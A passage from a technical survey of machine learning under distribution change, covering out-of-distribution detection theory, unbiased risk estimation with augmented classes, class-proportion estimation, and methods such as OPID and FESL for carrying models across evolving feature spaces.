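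Detection is more likely to be learnable if only a limited number of known distributions can occur. It is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule comes close to the best possible result both on the known instances and on every new class that might accompany them. This condition is easier to meet when new images differ clearly from known ones in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

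Their definition requires one training-set size that is sufficient for all cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker, non-uniform kind, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution. A non-uniform learner must still stop at some point with a good rule. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker definition.

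| Assumption about known and new instances | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | no | no |
| More than a given distance τ separates them | yes | yes, if the known region also has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | yes | yes, if the known region also has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the known region is convex | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
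| They do not overlap, the known region is convex, and the known distribution has a density | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

The learner for the second row accepts every point within τ of a training example and flags the rest. If every new instance is more than τ away from every possible known one, the accepted points must all be known. With τ = 0.5 and training readings of 10, 11, 12 and 13, the learner accepts everything from 9.5 to 13.5. It may wrongly flag a healthy reading of 14, but it never accepts a new instance, and more training data reduce the false alarms. SENCForest also accepts instances inside balls around known data, but it takes the radius from the data and has no such guarantee. Smooth densities help for a similar reason. If a new class has zero density at a known instance and its density can only rise slowly, very little of the class can lie nearby.

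Convexity means the straight line between any two points in the known region stays inside it. A learner can then accept everything enclosed by its training examples. This fails if nearly all known instances lie on the edge of a circle, because the shape enclosed by any finite number of them touches the edge only at those examples. The last row excludes such cases by requiring a density, which spreads the probability over an area instead of concentrating it on a curve.

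Limiting the richness of the family of rules is enough to make ordinary supervised learning possible. Fang's group had conjectured that the same would hold for detection whenever the family contains a perfect rule. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a family in which each rule accepts every point between 0 and 1 except one. The family is about as simple as an infinite family can be, but no finite set of known examples shows which point to exclude. They also proved that if the learner knows only that the classes do not overlap, it cannot guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the proportion of new instances. When 10 percent of instances are new, this bound is 9 percent, while a system that never flags anything has an error of 10 percent.

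The useful rows of the table require knowledge that a forest owner rarely has, such as the minimum distance between healthy readings and those of any future disease. This distance also depends on how the system represents its data. A neural network trained for another purpose can produce the same representation for two kinds of image that differ in thousands of pixels.

### What a cat-dog classifier makes of an airplane

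Many detectors reuse a classifier already trained on the known classes. They flag an input if the classifier is unsure of its label, or if the features it computes are far from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither signal measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. Their example is a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the classifier relies on pointed ears, for example, it might treat the wing tips as strong evidence of a cat. The airplane would then get a confident label and features typical of cats, so neither signal would flag it.

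A small network reproduced the problem. It learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, but its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new instance gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

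Larger networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gave a linear classifier examples of both known and new images. Even with examples of the new images, which a real detector lacks, the classifier could not fully separate the more difficult ones from the known images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Distance-based detectors also lose accuracy because they use irrelevant features along with useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the new class will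 look like.

Detectors based on uncertainty reject some known images and accept some new ones. A photograph showing several objects can leave the classifier unsure about the label even though it comes from the training distribution. When such photographs served as the known images, the AUROC for distinguishing them from new images was only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about known images. Li and colleagues compared 14 networks, setting the thresholds so that the detectors accepted 95 percent of known images. At those thresholds, the detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of new images on average.

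The figures were even higher for text, where a language model accepted over 90 percent of the examples from two other datasets. However, one of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the model's training data. Users may want the model to label SNLI's sentences confidently, so this result is weak evidence of a failure to detect new classes.

Several popular remedies did not remove the problem:

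- Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of other images improved detection on most tests, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of the known images by more than 10 percent.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for new images similar to the examples in that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as new but not hamsters and mice.
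- Measuring the disagreement among many models that all fit the training data became less useful as the training set grew, because the models came to agree on new inputs too.
- Scaling up helped slowly. A very large network trained on internet-scale data still had more than 5 percent of what Li and colleagues count as irreducible error on the hardest comparison.

A detector needs the ratio of the density of new instances to that of known ones, but training data from known classes provide only the known density. A model of that density can flag improbable inputs, but it does not show where new instances are likely. Suppose known instances follow a normal distribution around 0 and new ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The known density is 0.054 at both −2 and 2, so even a perfect model of it treats the two points alike, although new instances are almost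 3,000 times as common at 2 as at −2.

### How well such detectors do in practice

The critique concerns what these detectors can guarantee, and they often perform far better than their worst cases. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have favourable properties, such as gaps between classes, that the general theorems do not assume. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pre-training on many classes when a classifier is used this way, because a network trained on more classes has more features in which a new class can stand out. They also advise users to decide whether they want detection. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner probably wants its model to work on the new images rather than reject them.

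A more accurate classifier does not always make new classes easier to detect. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. The new images came from eight datasets. Up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2 percent, more accurate networks tended to allow better detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08, so further gains in accuracy did not bring better detection. Some modern training techniques, such as blending two pictures into one, compress the feature space and increase the overlap between known and new images.

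The choice of detector matters most in combination with the network. The kind of new image explained 34 percent of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21 percent. Both explained far more than the network or the detector alone. Several of the best-known detectors did best or nearly best on the standard network, on which their developers had probably tuned them.

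The experiments also support the distinction between an uncertain label and a new class. A detector that uses the classifier's highest class probability had an AUROC of 90.7 percent when the known images were ones the network had classified correctly, but only 67.7 percent when it had misclassified them. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7 percent in both cases. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors like GRAM that rely on distances or feature statistics. They studied one architecture in detail, and only a preliminary check supports extending the main findings to another type of network.

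### Subtracting the known classes from unlabelled data

Once a system is in use, it collects data that contain the new class, even if nobody has labelled them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, use such data to supply the missing half of the comparison. Their method, EULAC, assumes that the known classes themselves have not changed, so that the data in use are a mixture:

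P_te = θ · P_kc + (1 − θ) · P_ac

P_te is the distribution in use, P_kc that of the known classes, P_ac that of the new ones (which they call augmented classes), and θ the share of known instances. They call this the class shift condition. The labelled data show what P_kc looks like and the unlabelled data show P_te, so the contribution of the new classes is what remains after subtraction. In terms of the densities p of the instances x:

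(1 − θ) · p_ac(x) = p_te(x) − θ · p_kc(x)

Suppose θ is 0.8 and that at some point the density is 0.10 in use and 0.05 among known instances. The known classes account for 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.04 of the density in use, which leaves 0.06 for the new class, so an instance at this point has a 60 percent chance of being new. If the density among known instances were 0.12 instead, the known classes would account for 0.096, leaving 0.004 for the new class and a chance of only 4 percent.

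This calculation works even when the classes overlap. Some errors are then unavoidable, but a learner given θ can still approach the lowest achievable error. In the opening example, unlabelled readings would show whether a reading of 9 is more likely to come from a healthy tree or a diseased one.

EULAC does not estimate the densities themselves, which is difficult when there are many features. It applies the same subtraction to the risk. Shu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, give the simplest version, which works with any loss ℓ. The risk in use has one part for known instances and one for new ones:

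R(f) = θ · E_kc[ℓ(f(x), y)] + (1 − θ) · E_ac[ℓ(f(x), new)]

Nobody can compute the second part directly, because there are no labelled new instances. But it equals the loss from treating everything in use as new, minus the portion of that loss that comes from known instances. Substituting this gives

R(f) = θ · E_kc[ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), new)] + E_te[ℓ(f(x), new)]

Every term is now an average over data that the learner has. Suppose θ is 0.8 and each error has a loss of 1. On labelled instances, a classifier gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, including 6 percent that it flags as new. On unlabelled instances, it flags 23 percent as new. If "new" were the correct answer for every instance, the classifier's loss would be 0.94 on the labelled data and 0.77 on the unlabelled data. The estimated risk is 0.8 · (0.10 − 0.94) + 0.77 = 0.098, which means errors on 9.8 percent of instances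 in use. The estimate required no labelled example of the new class.

Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives an unbiased estimate, one that is correct on average over repeated samples. The learner can therefore use it to choose a method's settings as well as to train a model. With most earlier methods, the learner has to guess the settings because it cannot measure the error on a class it has never seen.

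### The convex form

The subtraction makes training harder, since minus signs can turn a bowl-shaped function into one with many separate low points. Zhang and colleagues avoid this for a common type of classifier that computes a score f_k(x) for each known class and another, f_ac(x), for the new one, then chooses the highest. For each score, a function ψ measures the loss. It is small when the score of the correct class is high and the other scores are low. After the substitution, the known instances contribute differences of the form ψ(z) − ψ(−z). If ψ satisfies

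ψ(z) − ψ(−z) = −z

these differences become straight lines, which do no harm. The logistic loss, ψ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), has this property. The risk becomes

R = θ · E_kc[f_ac(x) − f_y(x)] + E_te[ψ(f_ac(x)) + Σ ψ(−f_k(x))]

where the sum runs over the known classes. This expression is convex in the scores, so a kernel model, which combines similarities to the training examples, has no misleading low points. The first term pushes up the score of the correct class on labelled instances and pushes down the score for "new". The second raises the score for "new" on every unlabelled instance and lowers the others. Where labelled examples are common, the first effect wins, and where there are only unlabelled ones, the second does.

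Suppose there are K known classes, n_l labelled instances and n_u unlabelled instances. The gap between the learned model and the best model in its family is at most proportional to (K + 1)/√n_l + (K + 1)/√n_u. Quadrupling both datasets halves this bound, but adding more unlabelled data alone reduces only the second term.

With deep networks, the estimated risk can also fall below zero, which is impossible for a true risk, while actual performance gets worse. This happens because the estimate subtracts the loss from calling labelled instances new, and a flexible network can make that loss very large on examples it has memorised. Zhang and colleagues set the parts of the estimate that cause this to zero when they become negative. Shu and colleagues instead add a penalty that grows as the estimated risk on new instances falls further below zero. On photographs of house numbers, their penalty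 gave 86.5 percent accuracy, compared with 73.4 percent for a simple cut-off at zero.

### Estimating the share of known instances

All of these formulas require θ, and the data alone do not determine it. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an explicit construction. Suppose 80 percent of readings come from healthy trees and 20 percent from a new disease. The distribution of readings would be exactly the same if only 40 percent came from healthy trees and 60 percent came from a disease whose readings look healthy two times out of three. No amount of unlabelled data can therefore distinguish the two cases.

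Ruling out the second description requires an additional assumption. The usual one, irreducibility, is that the distribution of the new class is not a mixture containing the known distribution. The true θ is then the largest value for which the subtraction never produces a negative density. For example, if the density at some point is 0.08 in use and 0.10 among known instances, θ cannot exceed 0.8. Finding this largest value is called mixture proportion estimation.

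EULAC uses an estimator that Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari published in 2016. For each candidate value of θ, it subtracts the known distribution and measures how far the result is from the nearest valid probability distribution. Under a somewhat stronger separability condition, its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smaller dataset's size. The estimator works poorly with many features, so Zhang and colleagues first reduce each instance to the output probabilities of a preliminary classifier.

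The assumption can fail in a forest. If half of the diseased trees still give entirely normal readings, they will be counted as healthy, and the estimate of θ will be 0.9 instead of 0.8. Rare classes are also hard to detect. With 1,000 instances, an estimation error on the order of one over the square root of the sample size would be about 0.03, which is larger than the share of a new disease that accounts for 1 percent of readings.

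A wrong θ can change the model's decisions. At the point with a density of 0.10 in use and 0.12 among known instances, the chance of a new instance was 4 percent with θ at 0.8. If the learner uses a θ of 0.4 instead, it calculates 52 percent and flags the instance. In tests on handwritten digits with true values of θ from 0.1 to 0.9, Zhang and colleagues found that a wrong value clearly reduced performance, and that values that were too low did much more damage than those that were too high. Their estimator came close to the true values, but in these tests the new classes always made up at least a tenth of the data.

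For deep networks, they chose the θ that gave the lowest training loss instead of using the estimator, because a θ somewhat above the true value helped the networks train. This choice worked in their experiments, but the guarantees for a correctly estimated θ do not cover it.

### Experiments with unlabelled data

Zhang and colleagues tested the kernel version of EULAC on nine datasets, with half of the classes treated as new. Each run used 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled instances, plus 1,000 others for testing. EULAC had the highest F-measure, averaged over the classes, on eight of the datasets. Its largest lead was on sensor recordings of vehicles, where it scored 77.3 percent and the next best method scored 54.1. On the ninth dataset, a set of handwritten digits, a method that doesn't use unlabelled data scored 89.9 percent and EULAC scored 88.4.

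Unlabelled data did not help every method. Two of the competing methods also used it but often did worse than methods that did not, possibly because their default settings did not suit all the datasets. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled instances from 250 to 1,500 on three datasets, EULAC improved, while the older LACU-SVM stayed the same or got worse.

With deep networks, EULAC's benefit depended on how difficult the images were. On CIFAR-10, the small photographs that Bhatti and colleagues also used, EULAC reached an AUROC of 85.2 percent, compared with 69.9 for the best competitor. On handwritten digits and house numbers, the best competitor was within 0.2 points of EULAC. None of these competitors used unlabelled data containing the new classes, so the comparison reflects the value of such data at least as much as that of the method.

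Shu and colleagues' version, which uses a different loss and their penalty, was more accurate than EULAC on all ten datasets they tried. The difference ranged from 0.4 percentage points on one digit dataset to almost 20 on a texture dataset.

These methods need unlabelled data in which the new class already appears, so they cannot recognise the first infested tree. Zhang and colleagues left adapting EULAC to data streams for later work. A forest monitor could use a detector like SENCForest for immediate warnings and retrain with EULAC once it has collected enough readings, provided the healthy trees' readings have not changed in the meantime.

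### When the known classes change too

The class shift condition excludes even a change in the proportions of the known classes. Zhang and colleagues relax it by giving each known class k its own share θ_k:

P_te = Σ θ_k · P_k + (1 − Σ θ_k) · P_ac

The instances within each known class must still follow the same distribution P_k. Researchers call this open-set label shift, because it adds a new class to label shift, in which only the proportions of known classes change. The risk estimate has the same structure, but the learner must now estimate K shares instead of one. Zhang and colleagues changed the proportions of five known handwritten digits while five others appeared as new. The version with separate shares was the most accurate when the change was large, and about as accurate as the others when the proportions did not change. Shu and colleagues found the same with their estimator on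 two other sets of digits, where the version that ignored the change lost accuracy rapidly.

Estimating the shares one by one still requires an assumption like irreducibility for every class. Liu and colleagues replace it with an assumption about the shape of the distributions. They take one known class, with density f_0, as a reference and assume that every other class, including the new one, satisfies

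f_k(x) = f_0(x) · exp(α_k + β_k · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance, and α_k and β_k are numbers to be estimated. Normal distributions with the same spread but different centres fit this form with φ(x) = x, even though they overlap everywhere. The assumption makes it possible to choose between 80 and 40 percent healthy trees, because a mixture of healthy and diseased readings generally does not have this form even if each part does.

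Liu and colleagues fit the model by alternating between two steps. They calculate the probability that each unlabelled instance belongs to each class, then re-estimate the shares and the other parameters using these probabilities as weights. The method also provides confidence intervals for the shares, which earlier methods for this problem lacked, and it improved estimates and classification in simulations and on one real dataset. But it assumes something about the shape of the unlabelled class. If a new disease affects the readings in a way that φ(x) does not capture, the estimated shares may be wrong.

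Known classes can also change internally. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) gives an example in which the known classes are photographs of shops and workplaces. Each class contains unlabelled subtypes, and the mix of subtypes changes between training and use, while mountains and hills also appear as new classes. Background shift is the paper's term for any change in the distribution of known instances.

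Subtraction can then give badly wrong results. In the earlier example, the density at a point was 0.10 in use and 0.05 among the known training instances, and the new class seemed to account for 60 percent. If the density of known instances at this point has risen to 0.12 since training, they account for 0.096 of the 0.10 density in use, and the new class for only 4 percent. The learner still subtracts the old value, so it flags instances that are almost all known.

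Under open-set label shift, a new class can be recognised if some region contains no instances of it and each known class has instances of its own there. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that this condition is not enough under background shift. For every algorithm, there are cases where the condition holds and a perfect classifier exists, but the algorithm's expected error is still at least 50 percent.

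They therefore assume that some rule in the chosen family separates the new class perfectly from the known ones, and that instances of known classes in deployment stay within the region they occupied in training, even if their frequencies change. A rule that flags nothing in that region then flags only new instances in deployment. Their method, CoLOR, considers both the share of labelled instances that a detector flags, which are all false alarms, and the share of unlabelled instances that it flags. A classifier trained only to tell training data from deployment data may instead react to changes in the frequencies of known instances. CoLOR outperformed existing methods under background shift on images and product reviews, and its advantage was greatest when the new class was rare.

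Of these assumptions, a forest monitor is most likely to violate the second. If the team trained its model during a single summer, healthy trees in the first winter may produce readings outside the range seen in training. In the unlabelled data, these readings look just like a new disease, and CoLOR could not distinguish the two until someone inspects the trees.

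## Carrying a model over when old features give way to new ones

A model needs the same features it was trained on. Suppose foresters use a linear model that computes a disease score, 2a − 0.5b, from the readings a and b of two sensors, A and B. If they replace both with new sensors, C and D, the model no longer has a or b to multiply. A program can substitute the new readings, c and d, and still produce a number, but the number is meaningless unless C and D happen to measure what A and B measured.

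The data may not show which new sensor corresponds to which old one. Suppose A and B had the same range of readings and only A responded to disease. In one forest C replaces A and D replaces B, and in another D replaces A and C replaces B. The old labelled readings and the new unlabelled ones can look identical in both forests, so they can't settle whether C or D should get the weight of 2. Labels for the new readings would show which sensor matters, but a model trained from scratch could learn that from them too. Zhou therefore considers the old model no help if the two phases share neither features nor instances. Little carries over except knowledge that does not depend on the features, such as how common the disease is.

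Knowledge of what the features mean can link the old ones to the new. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) describes a system for clinical prediction that keeps its decision rules as a readable program, along with statistics and background knowledge about each variable. When the set of variables changes, the system deletes the statistics of the dropped variables and keeps the rest. It queries a large language model only about the added variables, then revises the old program instead of starting again. The approach depends on column names that have a meaning outside the table, such as "blood pressure" rather than "sensor 14".

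Without such descriptions, the learner has to use the data to link the old features to the new ones. Some old features may survive the change, or both sets of features may be available together for a short time.

### Using the features that survive

Sensors have different battery lives, so some old ones often still work after the foresters have installed new ones. Hou and Zhou (2016), in *One-Pass Learning with Incremental and Decremental Features*, use the survivors to carry knowledge across. Their method, OPID, starts work before the change, when the features that will vanish are still available. It trains two linear models at once. The full model has weights w and uses the whole instance x, while the small model has weights w_s and uses only the surviving part x^s. Training minimises

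Σ (w·x_i − y_i)² + Σ (w_s·x_i^s − y_i)² + α · Σ (w·x_i − w_s·x_i^s)² + γ · (‖w‖² + ‖w_s‖²)

- Σ (w·x_i − y_i)² is the error of the full model on the labels.
- Σ (w_s·x_i^s − y_i)² is the error of the small model on the same labels.
- α · Σ (w·x_i − w_s·x_i^s)² penalises disagreement between the two models, which is meant to press the full model's knowledge into the small one.
- γ · (‖w‖² + ‖w_s‖²) keeps all the weights small, so that neither model fits noise.

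The small model needs its own weights because a surviving feature may have to compensate for a lost one. Suppose the correct answer is 2s + v, where s survives, v vanishes, and v is on average half of s. When s = 4, the correct answer averages 8 + 2 = 10. Deleting v from the full model would give a prediction of 8, while the best weight for s alone, 2.5, gives 10.

OPID can compute its solution in a single pass over the data. The solution depends only on sums of products of features with each other and with labels, so the method adds each batch's contribution to two matrices and discards the batch. In a test with vehicle sensors, where 25 features vanished and 50 survived, the two matrices together had 16,000 entries, compared with 3.6 million feature values in the 48,000 training examples. The saving disappears when there are many features. For Gisette, a handwritten-digit dataset with almost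 5,000 features, the larger matrix had about 38 million entries, while the training data contained only 22 million values.

After the change, the small model computes a score from the surviving features of each new instance. OPID trains one classifier on this score alone and another on the score together with the new features, and combines the two. Since the score summarises the earlier data, a small batch of new labels may be enough.

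Hou and Zhou compared OPID with classifiers trained only on the labelled examples from after the change. On a DNA dataset with three classes, 50 features vanished, 80 survived and 50 were new. With 60 labelled examples after the change, OPID reached 92.5 percent accuracy, and a classifier trained on those examples alone reached 76.9 percent. With 300 examples, the figures were 93.5 and 88.6 percent. On the vehicle data, OPID's lead shrank from 6 percentage points with 60 examples to just over 1 with 480. The new DNA features alone predicted the class no better than chance, so OPID's benefit on that dataset came from the surviving features and the 1,200 earlier examples.

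### How much the lost features contribute

It is less clear that the vanished features helped. If γ is zero, the small model that minimises the joint objective is the one that ordinary least squares would find from the surviving features and the labels, whatever α is. The full model also uses the surviving features, so at the optimum its remaining errors are uncorrelated with them. Fitting the small model to the full model's predictions therefore gives the same weights as fitting it to the labels. In the example with s and v, both fits give a weight of 2.5. A positive γ can make the two solutions differ, but only because it shrinks the weights. All of OPID's competitors in the tests lacked the earlier data, so the results cannot separate the benefit of the lost features from that of a larger sample.

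Experiments with other models support the same conclusion. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) studied features that are available during training but not when the model is used. One technique it tested is a form of knowledge distillation in which a teacher model uses all the features and a student model, trained to imitate it, uses only the lasting ones. On records of online shoppers, the teacher, which also had click data, scored 73.2 on a ranking measure, while the student scored 62.9 and a plain model without click data scored 63.1. The student did not improve on the plain model on the other three real datasets either, although the teacher did better than the plain model on all four.

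In a simulation with 200 training examples, distillation raised accuracy from 87 to 95 percent. But the extra feature was each instance's exact distance from the boundary between the classes, and the plain model also reached 95 percent with 2,000 examples. Provodin and colleagues calculate that distillation without unlabelled data makes a linear model's estimated weights slightly less precise when the lost features are independent of the ones that remain.

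Unlabelled data could change this. Forest sensors produce far more readings than anyone can check on foot, and while all the sensors work, the full model can label these readings for the small one. OPID's disagreement penalty doesn't use labels, so one could extend it to the unlabelled readings, where it would add information that least squares on the labelled examples lacks.

### Learning a map during a short overlap

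If every old sensor fails, no old feature remains to help carry the model over. But foresters who know how long the batteries last can install the new sensors slightly early, so that both sets run together for a while. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) uses this overlap in a method called FESL. The old features are available for T₁ rounds, and the new ones are also available for the last B of these. Only the new features are available for the next T₂ rounds. In every round, the learner makes a prediction and then receives the true answer.

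During the overlap, FESL learns to reconstruct the old readings from the new ones. It looks for the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖x_old − Mᵀx_new‖²

over the B shared instances. The least-squares solution is

M = (Σ x_new x_newᵀ)⁻¹ · (Σ x_new x_oldᵀ)

With one sensor of each kind, M is a single number found by division. If the new sensor reads 1, 2 and 3 while the old one reads 2, 4 and 7, then M = (2 + 8 + 21)/(1 + 4 + 9) ≈ 2.21. A later reading of 5 from the new sensor becomes a recovered old-sensor reading of about 11.1, which the old model can use. Hou and colleagues chose a linear map because they considered it unrealistic to learn a complex one from so few instances.

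A short overlap may contain too few instances to determine even a linear map. The inverse in the formula exists only if there are at least as many shared instances as new features. In the FESL experiments, B was 5 or 10 for small datasets, 40 for a set of radio signals and 50 for news texts with more than 11,000 features. In at least 28 of the 30 datasets, the overlap was therefore too short for a unique solution. Many maps then fit the shared instances perfectly, and the program has to choose one, for example the one with the smallest entries.

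### Weighing the old model against a new one

After the switch, FESL maintains two linear models. The old model receives recovered readings, and a new model starts from random weights and receives the new readings directly. Both continue to learn by online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each label arrives to reduce the loss. The old model should be better at first, and the new one should catch up as labels accumulate, but nobody knows in advance when it will.

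FESL's first version combines the two predictions in a weighted average. After each round, it multiplies the weight α_i of model i by a factor that depends on the model's loss ℓ_i, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

α_i ← α_i · exp(−η · ℓ_i) / Σ α_j · exp(−η · ℓ_j)

The constant η is √(8·ln 2/T₂), or about 0.074 for 1,000 rounds. Suppose the old model loses 0.2 per round and the new one 0.6. After 20 rounds, the old model's total loss is 8 lower than the new one's, and its weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.64. After 100 rounds, its total loss is 40 lower and its weight is 0.95.

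If the loss is convex in the prediction and always between 0 and 1, the total loss L of the combination after the switch satisfies

L ≤ min(L₁, L₂) + √((T₂/2)·ln 2)

where L₁ and L₂ are the total losses of the two models. For T₂ = 1,000, the extra term is √(500·0.693) ≈ 18.6, or about 0.019 per round. It grows only with the square root of T₂, so for 4,000 rounds it doubles in total and halves per round.

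The proof follows the sum of the two weights before rescaling, e^(−ηL₁) + e^(−ηL₂), which is 2 at the start. At the end, the sum is at least e^(−η·min(L₁, L₂)), because it includes the term for the better model. In each round, its logarithm also falls by at least η times the loss of the combined prediction, minus η²/8. Putting the two facts together gives

L ≤ min(L₁, L₂) + (ln 2)/η + η·T₂/8

The first extra term grows as η shrinks, because the weights react more slowly, and the second grows as η increases. FESL chooses η so that the two terms are equal, which makes each 9.3 for 1,000 rounds.

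The bound does not limit the better model's own loss. It guarantees that the combination beats restarting only if the old model's total loss is lower than the new model's by more than the extra term. The assumption about the loss also matters, because FESL's classification loss equals 1 at a score of zero and is higher for every wrong answer. The extra term therefore has to grow in proportion to the largest possible loss.

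### Selecting one model at a time

A weighted average can be slow to shift toward the model that is now better. In the example above, the old model leads by 40 after 100 rounds. If the new model then does better by 0.1 per round, the two weights will take another 400 rounds to become equal.

FESL's second version selects one model at random in each round, with probabilities given by the weights. After each update, it takes a small share of the total weight, 1/(T₂ − 1), and divides it equally between the two models so that neither weight becomes negligible. With 1,000 rounds and this version's value of η, a model that has fallen far behind needs a total loss only about 28 lower than the other model's over later rounds to regain equal weight.

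The guarantee for selection compares its expected loss with a more demanding standard, which uses the old model up to the best possible moment s and the new model afterwards:

L ≤ min over s of L^s + √((T₂/2)·(2·ln 2 + H(δ)/δ))

Here L^s is the loss of switching after round s, δ is 1/(T₂ − 1), and H(δ) = −δ·ln δ − (1 − δ)·ln(1 − δ). For 1,000 rounds the extra term is about 68, compared with 18.6 for the combination.

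Hou and colleagues conclude that selection has the tighter bound, because one well-timed switch always does at least as well as either model alone. That follows only if the switch reduces the total loss enough. Suppose the old model loses 0.2 per round for 200 rounds and 0.25 for the next 800, while the new model loses 0.5 and then 0.15. Their total losses are 240 and 220. Switching after round 200 would bring the total to 160, which is 60 less than the new model alone. The bounds are then about 239 for combination and 228 for selection. If the switch saved less than about 50, combination would have the tighter bound.

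### Where the old model helps, and why its advantage fades

Hou and colleagues tested FESL on 30 datasets. Nine were ordinary datasets, for which they made a second feature space by multiplying the features by a random matrix. Twenty came from Reuters news texts in five languages, with the words of one language as the old features and those of another as the new ones. The last was a real case of replaced sensors. Aerials around a room received signals from radio tags (RFID), and the task was to predict the coordinates of moving goods. The table shows percentage accuracy after the switch for six of the datasets.

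| Dataset | New model only (restart) | Old model on recovered features | FESL, combination | FESL, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 76.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| svmguide3 | 68.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| diabetes | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Reuters, English to French | 90.2 | 84.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Reuters, Italian to German | 84.9 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| Reuters, German to Italian | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 85.1 |

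FESL stayed close to the better of its two models, as expected from the bound. It did much better than restarting on some of the small datasets, but on the Reuters texts, combining the models never gained more than 0.3 points. Combining the models and selecting one gave results within 0.4 points of each other on every dataset.

The length of the stream explains much of the contrast. The australian dataset, which concerns credit applications, had only about 345 rounds after the switch, so the new model spent most of them learning. The English–French stream had more than 9,000, so the early period, when the old model was ahead, barely affects the average. On the radio data, which had 450 instances in each feature space, the old model with recovered readings had a lower loss than the restarted one throughout.

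Hou and colleagues attribute the fading advantage to recovery errors that accumulate as the old model keeps learning from reconstructed data. A more basic reason is that a linear model applied to linearly recovered readings is just another linear model on the new features, since w₁·(Mᵀx) = (M·w₁)·x. The old model is therefore a good starting point, but the new model can eventually learn anything the old one can express. The old model is also more restricted, because its weights must always have the form M·w₁. With 50 shared texts and the usual choice of the smallest map, it always gives a weight of zero to a French word that appears in none of those texts, however informative the word later turns out to be, while the new model can learn a weight for it.

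The small datasets also favoured FESL because their new features were generated from the old ones with a random matrix, so the relation between the two was linear. Two generations of real sensors may not be related so simply.

### Rare labels and limited memory

FESL needs the true answer after every prediction, and a forest owner who must inspect a tree to obtain each label can't provide that. Hou, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams*, adapted FESL to streams with few labels. Their version, SF²EL, assumes that similar instances usually have the same label. When a new instance x_t arrives, the method adds the penalty

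Σ w_st · (f(x_s) − f(x_t))²

over earlier instances x_s, where w_st is close to 1 for very similar instances and close to 0 for different ones. The model can therefore learn from an unlabelled reading by bringing its prediction closer to those for similar readings.

The penalty requires stored instances, so SF²EL keeps a buffer of fixed size b. Once the buffer is full, the instance at time t enters with probability b/t and replaces a randomly chosen stored instance. Every instance seen so far is then equally likely to be in the buffer. For a buffer of 60 instances, that probability is 10 percent after 600 rounds. The guarantee has the same form as FESL's, with an extra term of √(T₂·ln 2), about 26.3 for 1,000 rounds. But the guarantee applies to a risk that includes the similarity penalty, so it does not directly bound the number of wrong answers.

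When 30 percent of instances had labels, SF²EL was the most accurate method, or tied for the best, on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, HTRU_2, it scored 91.2 percent, while the old model on recovered features scored 94.4 with the same similarity penalty. The result on the radio data was the opposite of the earlier experiment's. In a classification task with few labels, the old model on recovered features reached only 57.1 percent, compared with 68.7 for restarting and 69.0 for SF²EL, so nearly all of SF²EL's accuracy there came from the new model.

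A larger buffer improved accuracy on the radio data, from 54.2 percent with 10 stored instances to 69.0 percent with 60. On two interleaved spirals, an artificial dataset that fits the similarity assumption perfectly, the same change raised accuracy from 29.0 percent, which is worse than random guessing between the two classes, to 93.9 percent. Storing 60 radio readings with 72 features takes about 17 KB at four bytes per number, which is more memory than the small processors in some sensors have. The tests also used datasets where similar instances tend to share a label. Most of FESL's text datasets lack this property, and the SF²EL tests did not include them.

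### Where the map fails

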